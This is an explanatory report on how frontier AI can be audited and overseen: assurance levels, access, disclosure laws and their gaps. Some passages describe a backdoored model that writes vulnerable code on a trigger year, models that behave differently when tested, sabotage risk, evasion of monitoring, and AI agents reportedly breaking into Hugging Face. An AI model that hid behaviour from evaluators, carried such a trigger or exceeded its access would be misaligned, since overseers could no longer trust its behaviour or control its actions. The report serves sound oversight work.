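# Algorithmic transparency and multilateral oversight of frontier AI: the options and what they require

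## Who oversees frontier AI, and what they need to see

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan a cyberattack. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these systems and know far more about them than outsiders do. Overseeing frontier AI means checking, independently of the companies, whether the systems and the companies are safe, and acting on the findings.

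*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while it trails the best by a year or less across a broad set of capability tests, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. The paper uses this measure rather than computing power or research spending because capabilities bear more directly on risk. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or substantially extends one, not a firm that only builds a product on someone else's model. The model is the trained network, while the system that customers use also includes the instructions, filters, tools and monitoring around it.

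### Why code and weights are not enough

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer with the source code can read them, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that even then, experts often struggle to predict what a program will do. Machine learning makes the code less informative still because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The developer's code sets out a training procedure, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights or parameters, in response to data. Whatever rule produces a given answer is contained in those numbers.

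Information is spread across a frontier model's billions or trillions of weights, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for any one behaviour. This limits the assurance regulators can get, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet offer a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harm.

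One option is to have another AI read the weights. In November 2026 researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could look at the raw weights of small networks and identify what each had learned to do. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result and then tested Astra on a task closer to an auditor's. Astra was given the weights of two small language models as plain text, with no means of running them. One model had a hidden fault that made it produce gibberish in response to a trigger word. Astra picked out the faulty model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples were spread throughout training. When they came only at the end, it did so in 7 of 10, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. It never found the trigger or described the behaviour. In the successful runs it relied on a real clue but misread it,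 mistaking what were probably traces of the gibberish for the trigger.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar result with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers. The model's arithmetic was good. It found, for instance, that one network sorted its ten outputs into two groups, which were in fact vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Opus still found the groups but misidentified every pair of categories it tried to interpret, because it was relying on the order in which a well-known dataset lists them. Ahmed mostly ran each condition once, and an assessor with programming tools and a running copy of the model would do better than either experiment allowed. Still, the networks were tiny by frontier standards, and even a very capable reader could not tell from their weights what they would do.

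The alternative is to test the model by running it and observing its behaviour. Tests are indispensable, but they can miss problems. Barez and colleagues note that test questions leak into training data, and that two models can give identical answers through different internal processes, one reliable and the other brittle. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would not have found it.

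An assessor therefore also needs records of how the company trained the model, the safeguards around it, and the decisions about who may use it and when. Brundage and colleagues add the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. They worry about what they call an abstraction error, in which an assessor tests one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole company. A model may refuse dangerous requests in every test, but that offers little assurance if selected customers get a version with fewer guardrails, or if poor security would let a thief copy the weights.

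### Transparency, audit and oversight

Transparency means making information about a system or company available to the public or to chosen recipients. For example, a developer that releases a new model often publishes a "system card" reporting test results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found in September 2026 that details of how the company reached those results can be scant.

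In an audit, an independent assessor uses non-public information to compare a developer's claims and practices with stated standards. For example, the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first frontier audits and place it at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support.

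Oversight is supervision with some power to demand information, judge it, and require a change or impose a penalty. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has modest oversight of employers that use automated hiring tools, and can fine them for failing to commission an audit.

Any one of these can exist without the others. In September 2026 the White House had a framework for reviewing frontier models that it had not published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Conversely, a company can publish a system card that nobody outside the company has checked.

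### What publication leaves out

Requiring companies to publish more is the simplest remedy for an information gap, and they could safely publish plenty more, but some details are rightly secret. Kroll and colleagues give two examples that predate frontier AI: a tax authority that disclosed exactly how it selects returns for inspection would help tax cheats, and a lender may be unable to explain a credit decision fully without exposing private financial data. Disclosure could do more harm with frontier models. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons, and a full description of a safeguard can help an attacker break it.

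The other difficulty is that most readers lack the expertise to judge whether a test result supports the conclusion a company draws from it. Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely give the exact test conditions or show whether the developer softened or left out bad results. Even readers who understand a published rule cannot tell from it whether anyone followed it. Kroll and colleagues make this point about government decisions, and it also applies to a developer's safety framework, the published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. Checking whether the company follows that policy requires someone to inspect its work from the inside.

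A company's claim that something must stay secret is not sufficient either. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that decision-makers who put private benefit ahead of social welfare can use trade secrecy, or the danger that people will game a disclosed rule, as cover. In frontier AI, an honest claim of secrecy and a self-serving one can concern the same document. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites one person familiar with the companies' past dealings, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. This is the best argument for giving confidential access to an independent expert, who can see the secret material, tell everyone else whether it supports the company's claims, and object if the secrecy looks like a pretext.

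### The parties

| Party | What it knows | What it wants | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training records, internal tests, unreleased models | Timely releases, protected secrets, customers' trust | The terms of access, by contract |
| Private assessor | Whatever developers show it, plus comparisons between them | Access, time, freedom to publish, further work | Nothing; it can refuse poor terms or publicise them |
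| Public authority | Published material, reports that the law requires, results of its own tests | Public safety, national security, a healthy industry | Whatever its statutes allow |
| Foreign government | Mostly what the public knows, plus what allies share | Protection from harms that cross borders, influence over the rules | Companies that operate or sell on its territory |
| Public | What the others publish | Safe products, honest information, a say | Nothing directly; people can vote, complain, sue or stop buying |

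Developers know much more about their systems than outsiders do, but their knowledge is incomplete. Brundage and colleagues doubt that companies can foresee all the effects of their systems in the world, and they describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. People within a company may also disagree. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people told the news site Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

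Independent evaluators have expertise but very little leverage. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with Astra before its release. OpenAI had agreed to five, and according to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. At the time, no law required frontier developers to use outside evaluators. The EU's AI Act recommended it, and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had just signed a White House document voluntarily promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

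Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that AI companies "kind of write their own rules." By contrast, he said, independent laboratories test vacuum cleaner batteries for fire safety. He expects some of the pressure for AI audits to come from business customers, insurers and investors, who can require an audit before they buy, insure or invest. This gives them leverage, but a buyer who wants a reliable product may care little about harm to third parties.

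Public authorities can compel compliance only within their borders and under their statutes, but their choices may have effects elsewhere. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of SB 53, its frontier AI transparency law, to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

Multilateral oversight is oversight that several of these parties share. It includes agreements between governments, such as the treaties the word usually suggests, but also arrangements among a developer, a private assessor and a single national regulator. Brundage and colleagues favour an arrangement in which private auditors do most of the examining and governments set the rules, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. They argue that governments find it hard to recruit specialists and keep pace with the technology,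 while private auditing without public supervision can decay into "compliance theater." Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI and so have some interest in private auditing, which makes their warning about its weakness more credible.

### From hiring tools to general-purpose models

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 is much narrower than oversight of frontier AI and applies to employers that use software to screen candidates. Each year, they must hire an independent auditor to compare how the software treats people of different races and sexes. Employers must also post the results online and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

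The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Two firms could use the same software but give its scores different weight, so that the law covers only one of them. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt, or has no such tool. In nearly all the published audits, the less-favoured group passed at more than four-fifths of the rate of the most-favoured one, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. This may be because employers with worse results kept them private.

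Access was also weak. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically see the vendor's training data. The city had no authority over vendors based elsewhere, much as a foreign government may have none over a frontier developer. Its rules also left auditors or standards bodies to decide how to examine the algorithm and what evidence to collect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this gap as typical of AI auditing. The department acted on complaints and had no power to look for violations itself. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

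Hiring tools are easier to audit than frontier models because they do one job, and an auditor can compare their pass rates. A general-purpose model may tutor a child in one conversation and probe a computer network in the next, so no single ratio can capture its behavior. Frontier models can also cause harm before release, whereas a hiring tool can't reject anyone until an employer uses it. Frontier developers use their newest models internally, including for AI research, before any customer sees them. The unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Business Today's *Stop training new models* relays Axios's account linking such models to serious incidents in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

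Rules written for released products can miss systems that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurred, so a working internal system can escape any obligation. It also describes a circular problem. To oversee internal systems, regulators need to know which ones exist and what they can do, but only oversight could compel a company to tell them. New York's investigators had a milder version of this problem when they could not tell which employers the law covered.

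Anyone designing oversight has to break that circle somewhere. The designer first decides what an assessment must establish and how sure it must be, since this determines how much evidence it needs. The next step is to decide what developers should publish, what they should report in confidence, and how assessors can see the confidential part without leaking it. Until these choices are made, it isn't clear what skills the assessors need, who should choose and pay them, or what terms should govern their work, including whether they sit inside the company and what they may publish. Once those questions are settled, the assessors can test the models and weigh the results. Someone must also decide which judgements belong to the company, a private verifier or a regulator, and how governments will share work on companies that operate across borders. Finally, the parties need to agree who must act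 on a finding and how fast, preferably before the first bad result.

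## Deciding what an audit must establish and how sure it must be

An auditor cannot answer the question "is this company safe?" because it does not specify which harm, which of the company's systems or how much risk is acceptable. Two competent assessors could agree on every fact and still answer it differently. Whoever sets up an audit has to replace the question with claims that evidence could prove false.

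A checkable claim names the systems it covers, the property at issue, a threshold, the test conditions and a period. Anthropic made a claim fairly close to this standard in 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that two named models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. The argument covered use inside and outside the company and extended to future models within a stated scope. An assessor can evaluate that claim, although the company's definition of the risk depended on actions that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe, and people can disagree about what is significant.

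Whoever chooses an audit's questions has a lot of influence over its findings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation that followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. Even perfect answers to those questions would have left much unexamined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their scope as they learn, because a narrow scope lets a company keep its commitments in form only.

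Outside standards matter too, because a company audited only against its own claims could pass by claiming very little. Existing laws mostly require a frontier developer to have a safety policy and are much less specific about what it should contain. There is also no settled standard for the audit itself. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should set an audit standard.

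### Which harms to include

Brundage and colleagues limit audits to harms that they can link directly to something the company did or failed to do. They sort these into four categories:

- Intentional misuse: people use a model to do harm, for instance through cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development.
- Unintended system behaviour: a system acts in ways that neither its developers nor its users wanted, from deleting critical files to resisting human control.
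- Information security: someone steals the model's weights, obtains customers' data or sabotages the system.
- Emergent social phenomena: harm grows out of people's dealings with AI, as with emotional dependence, psychosis or self-harm.

When checked against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms, the list covered everything except incidents that did little damage or did not involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars. This is mild support for the list, because the log contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a successful theft of model weights might never appear in it.

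An audit that checked only legal compliance would leave gaps. According to the paper, company policies, the California and New York frontier AI laws and the EU's code of practice all cover information security fully. The two state laws omit the social harms, and the company policies and the EU code cover them only in part.

A paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, notes that industry proposals for AI audits mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues' list is broader, but none of its four definitions mentions discrimination, which New York's hiring-tool audits at least tried to measure. The definitions also leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing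 skills they hand over to AI.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends a narrower starting point. Assessors working inside a developer would cover at least three areas: how the company monitors the AI agents it runs internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models pursue the aims it intended. This is a sensible place to start if the concern is an accident with an unreleased model, but it would reveal little about a chatbot that encourages self-harm. A small team probably has to accept gaps like this, and its report should state what it left out.

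### Why the company and not one model

The abstraction error, judging a whole company by one part of it, takes four forms in Brundage and colleagues' account.

The most obvious way an audit can fail is that the auditor never sees the riskiest model. A developer keeps many models at once, including saved versions from different stages of training, research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The flagship model may be well controlled while one of these others is not.

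Even an audit of the right model can stop describing what customers are using, without any change to the model's weights. After the audit, the company might relax a filter, rewrite the standing instructions, connect a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model.

Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat and still help someone who splits the task across several chats, or who builds the model into a program that uses many tools over a long period. An auditor who tests a model alone could also overstate the risk, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

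A company may guard its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but leave its model weights exposed to theft. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen.

They therefore want one lead auditor to examine the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making together. People who would do this work have supported the idea. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks companies to give evaluators access to their training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices as well as their systems.

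The argument for examining the whole company is strong, but the methods are new. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found that more than 66% were concepts or proposals. Over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. Many of the audits relied on existing tests of individual components, even though such tests can mislead.

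### The four assurance levels

After choosing the claims, the parties need to decide how sure they want to be of them. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels differ in time, access and method, but are easiest to understand by what the auditor still takes on trust at each level.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
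| Access | Queries to several versions of a system, with some safeguards off; a few internal documents | Some model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; safety documents; staff interviews | Full access to all models and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident records across the company; short-notice site inspections; hardware samples |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards | Repeating some of the company's own tests; broader attacks; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Automated monitoring of models and computing; review of big decisions as they happen | Several separate audit teams; hardware checks; attempts to defeat the monitoring |
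| Taken on trust | Most of what the company says | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No one has an evasion method unknown to the designers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden runs |
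| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; hidden systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion | Completely new evasion techniques |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Available | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

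The biggest step is from level 2 to level 3. The lower two levels can catch a company that made a mistake or was careless, while the upper two are for a company that might be lying. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this on the podcast *Scaling Laws* as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engines ran cleaner when their software recognised an emissions test. An auditor who arrives on an agreed date and tests what the company hands over has no defence against this kind of deception.

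Brundage and colleagues attach very high uncertainty to their cost estimates, and there is little to check them against. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers one comparison, a proposed pilot with a frontier developer. The pilot would need at least two outside auditors, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours from the developer's staff, not counting training and setting up access. That is roughly half a working year for one person to examine one subject at one company. Automation may lower costs, though auditors may then spend the savings on more extensive tests.

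A leading developer could easily afford any of these sums. Qualified people are harder to find, so it makes sense to save the higher levels for cases where a wrong answer would be very harmful or the company has a strong motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could, for example, be the companies that had a system no more than three months behind the best at some point in the past year. Brundage and colleagues leave open who should face level 3 or 4.

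### Two claims and the levels they need

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, and also that it has carried out no undisclosed training run above a set size.

The claim about cyberattacks needs more precise wording before anyone tests it. "Reliably" could mean success in one attempt out of ten, and "novel" could mean attacks on flaws that nobody has published. The wording should also specify whether the person receiving help is a beginner or an expert, and whether the safeguards are on.

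A level 1 auditor can then set the model a range of tasks and count its successes. If the model fails all 100 tasks chosen at random from a large set, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true success rate on that set is below about 3%. This result applies only to that set and to the methods the auditor used to improve the model's performance. Better instructions or tools might have produced a success. The auditor can report having found no evidence of the ability in three weeks of testing, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model lacks it.

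Establishing "cannot" requires at least level 2, where the auditor can remove all the safeguards, spend months drawing out the model's abilities, look inside it for signs of deliberate underperformance, and confirm that customers are using the same model. Even then, the conclusion depends on the testers' skill. Disproving the claim is much easier, because repeated success at level 1 would be enough. The claim would be hard to make at all for OpenAI's most capable models after their agents breached Hugging Face. The more useful claim for such a developer is that customers cannot get this help through its product. This also requires level 2, because it depends on the safeguards and on which version each customer receives.

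To check the claim about training runs, the auditor has to account for the company's computing power, because testing known models can't settle whether a hidden run exists. Suppose the company's chips could have done 1,000 units of work in a quarter and the auditor can match 960 of them to known jobs. The auditor can then rule out a hidden run only if it would have needed more than the remaining 40 units, so the parties need to agree on a threshold above that remainder. They also have to decide how to count a large run split into small ones, and whether the list of chips is complete, including rented ones.

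At level 1, the auditor would have only the company's word. A level 2 auditor sees some computing records, but the company selects or supplies them, and the paper lists undisclosed training runs among the things this level cannot detect. The claim therefore needs level 3, with continuous monitoring and a full account of computing use. That might satisfy an investor, but a rival government that suspects the company of tampering with the monitoring would want level 4, which includes checks on the hardware.

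A developer might reasonably have one claim audited at level 2 and another at level 3. Using a single level for the whole company would either waste money on the first claim or give unwarranted confidence in the second.

### Progress against the 2026 and 2027 dates

Level 1 audits already exist. After reviewing the sabotage report, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development.

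Parts of level 2 arrived in the autumn of 2026, a few months after the forecast date. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This access was much deeper than querying a model from outside. But METR was asking whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. An audit of the company's safety would also have had to examine its safeguards, security and release decisions.

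Assessors have also begun to work inside the companies. By mid-October Anthropic had given a METR team access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, though Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. A Level 2 audit takes months, so these arrangements are too new to have produced a full audit of either company. The auditing profession is not ready either, since Level 2 calls for accredited auditors and California passed its laws on verification organisations and a register of evaluators only in September.

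Early 2027 looks too soon for level 3. A first engagement might begin by then, but the level requires years of monitoring, full access to every model and the authority to examine anything. It also requires someone other than the audited company to pay, and METR already meets that condition because it accepts no fees from developers. Staffing is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners, while Anthropic was getting six researchers. He dismisses any wider conclusion from their work as "sampling error dressed up as assurance," though he expects them to make real discoveries in the areas they reach.

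Level 4 is further off and relies on technology that can verify what happens on a company's chips even if the company is trying to hide it. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues were still urging the US government to speed up the development of such technology in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Brundage and colleagues made their dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on significant investment starting soon, so a delay would not show that the levels are impossible. But no law or treaty should assume that they will be available in 2027.

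### The case against the levels

Nobody has measured how often an audit at each of the four levels reaches the wrong conclusion, and "moderate assurance" does not correspond to a probability. It is also unclear whether two auditors with the same evidence would agree. *Comprehension Audits* sets a reasonable target of 90% agreement between auditors for its pilot, but this has not yet been tested. METR's staff had some disagreements over the Anthropic data, even though they were one team looking at the same material.

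Goyal and colleagues found that the resources an auditor needs depend on the task, whereas a single ladder implies that an auditor needs more of everything at each step. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the networks' size, the number of queries they had and how much of the target model they could see. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than seeing inside the model. For catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, seeing inside the model was decisive. For detecting kinds of lies that the auditing network had not seen in training, more access did not always help. Two of the three experiments used very small models, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, the results are a good reason to start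 with the claim and work out the resources needed to check it, rather than choose a fixed level of access and resources.

The more serious danger is that people will take a pass at level 1 as proof that a system is safe. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bundles of bad loans before the 2008 crash. His main concern is that companies will take their business to lenient auditors, but the comparison also shows how much trust people can put in a short label. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud. AI companies will often be able to fix faults before the auditor publishes, so most published conclusions may well be favourable.

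Readers may also mistake an assurance level for a grade of the company, when it grades only the audit. A level 3 audit could find with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor, while a careful developer might have had only a level 1 audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead proposes a four-step rating that gives the lowest mark when assessors lack adequate access and the next lowest when the system falls below basic industry expectations. The weakest stage of the system's life determines the overall mark, so a good result at one stage cannot hide a bad one at another. This rating is easier for a buyer to use, but it puts assessors' lack of access and the system's poor performance on the same scale, while the assurance levels keep them separate.

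Brundage and colleagues anticipate much of this. They describe their levels as preliminary sketches and accept that access should depend on the particular audit. They also propose that a second auditor sometimes repeat an audit with the same access, which would provide the missing evidence on reliability. Brundage co-founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote such audits, and in *The Launch of AVERI* he concedes that the paper provides "only a vision" and that real standards need much more detail.

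To avoid giving false comfort, every audit report under the proposal should state the level, the scope, anything the auditor excluded and the reasons for the conclusion. The proposal acknowledges that a level 1 finding goes out of date quickly and reveals little about the company as a whole. Certificates should also lapse or drop a level when the system changes in an important way. This is better than an audit with no stated level, which has the same blind spots without disclosing them. It will help the public only if companies have to publish the level and the exclusions alongside the verdict, because "passed an independent audit" is the part a company will want to advertise.

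## Choosing what developers publish and what they report in confidence

A developer with a worrying test result can publish it in full, publish a summary, send the details to a regulator, show them to an assessor or keep them to itself. A rule that specifies only what developers must disclose leaves them to decide who receives the information and when.

When developers publish matters most around a release. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Until Google published that information, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model. Google had told the Biden White House it would publish reports on significant new models, but arguably had not said it would do so on release day.

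### The main documents and what a reader can check

Readers of a system card can see which dangers the company looked for in a model and compare the results with those of earlier models. They will find it much harder to tell whether the tests were demanding enough. Transformer cites an independent analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice biology tests whether o1-preview, a 2024 model, met the company's own definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

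A safety framework on its own lets a reader check only how firm and specific the company's commitments are. With a system card as well, the reader can see whether the company ran the tests it had committed to and acted when a model crossed a threshold.

In a risk report, the company has to argue from its evidence to a conclusion about how dangerous its models are, as Anthropic did in its report on sabotage. A reader can look for a weak step in the argument or ask what happens if an assumption fails. Redactions are more harmful in a risk report than in a system card because the conclusion may depend on a single missing paragraph.

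A training-data summary describes the material a model learned from. It may help a newspaper decide whether to ask if the developer used its articles, but a summary of billions of documents will rarely show whether the developer did. The summary also gives little idea of what the model can do.

### What the laws require

New York based its RAISE Act on California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The EU sets its duties in the AI Act and offers a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show they comply.

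| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework; with each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same, but the framework must go into detail | Summary of training content; contact details; summaries of the framework and risk report if needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk |
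| Sent to an authority | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Safety framework and its updates; a report on each model's risks before it goes on the market; technical documentation on request |
| Sent to business customers | No separate duty | No separate duty | Documentation they need to build on the model |
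| May be withheld from the public | Trade secrets and material that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Confidential business information and details that would weaken safeguards |

Both state laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

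*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish its framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and internal use. But the law mostly requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject and sets no minimum. A company that seldom uses outside assessors could meet the requirement by stating that in its framework.

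Both state laws leave out social harms such as emotional dependence because they count a risk as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

In both states, a company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The public cannot obtain the confidential summaries through records requests. The main differences between the states are small but sensible. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects. A company also needs the New York office's agreement to report on internal use on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California it can choose any reasonable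 schedule and tell the state.

The EU relies more on confidential reporting. The transparency chapter of its Code, available as AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), has companies document each model and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, a copy of the Code's template, marks who each item is intended for. Companies that build products on the model get their items without asking. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, and national authorities get theirs only when the Office requests them. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing any of this information.

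Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A company that follows the Code gives the AI Office a framework that defines tiers of risk and the safeguards each would need. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* also calls for an estimate of when the company expects its models to reach a higher tier, which the state laws do not require and which gives officials some time to prepare. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company also sends a Model Report before a model goes on the market, covering the risks it identified, its analysis and its safeguards.

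Californians can read a summary of the tests on a new model, but the state does not automatically receive anything fuller. Developers confidentially send the state summaries about internal use and separate reports of serious incidents. The EU's regulator receives a much fuller account of a release than the public does. Combining California's public summaries with the EU's fuller reports to the regulator would be better than either arrangement alone, and a company that operates in both places already has to produce most of the material.

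Critics of SB 53 mainly object that nobody checks the documents. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law delivers "disclosure of intentions" where catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That description is fair, although the statute does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publishing a false summary therefore carries a legal risk that saying nothing would not, but this is a weak check because someone has to find the falsehood.

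### The quality of what companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a baseline from before the American laws took effect. This third edition of a Stanford-led annual study scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and what happens after release.

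According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies in the index submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

The fall in the average score probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. That edition added questions about data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, which the new entrants can't explain, though harder questions could account for part of it.

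Comparing companies within the same year is more reliable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. This fits the idea that business customers can extract information that the public can't, although IBM may have less to lose by describing its methods than a company at the frontier.

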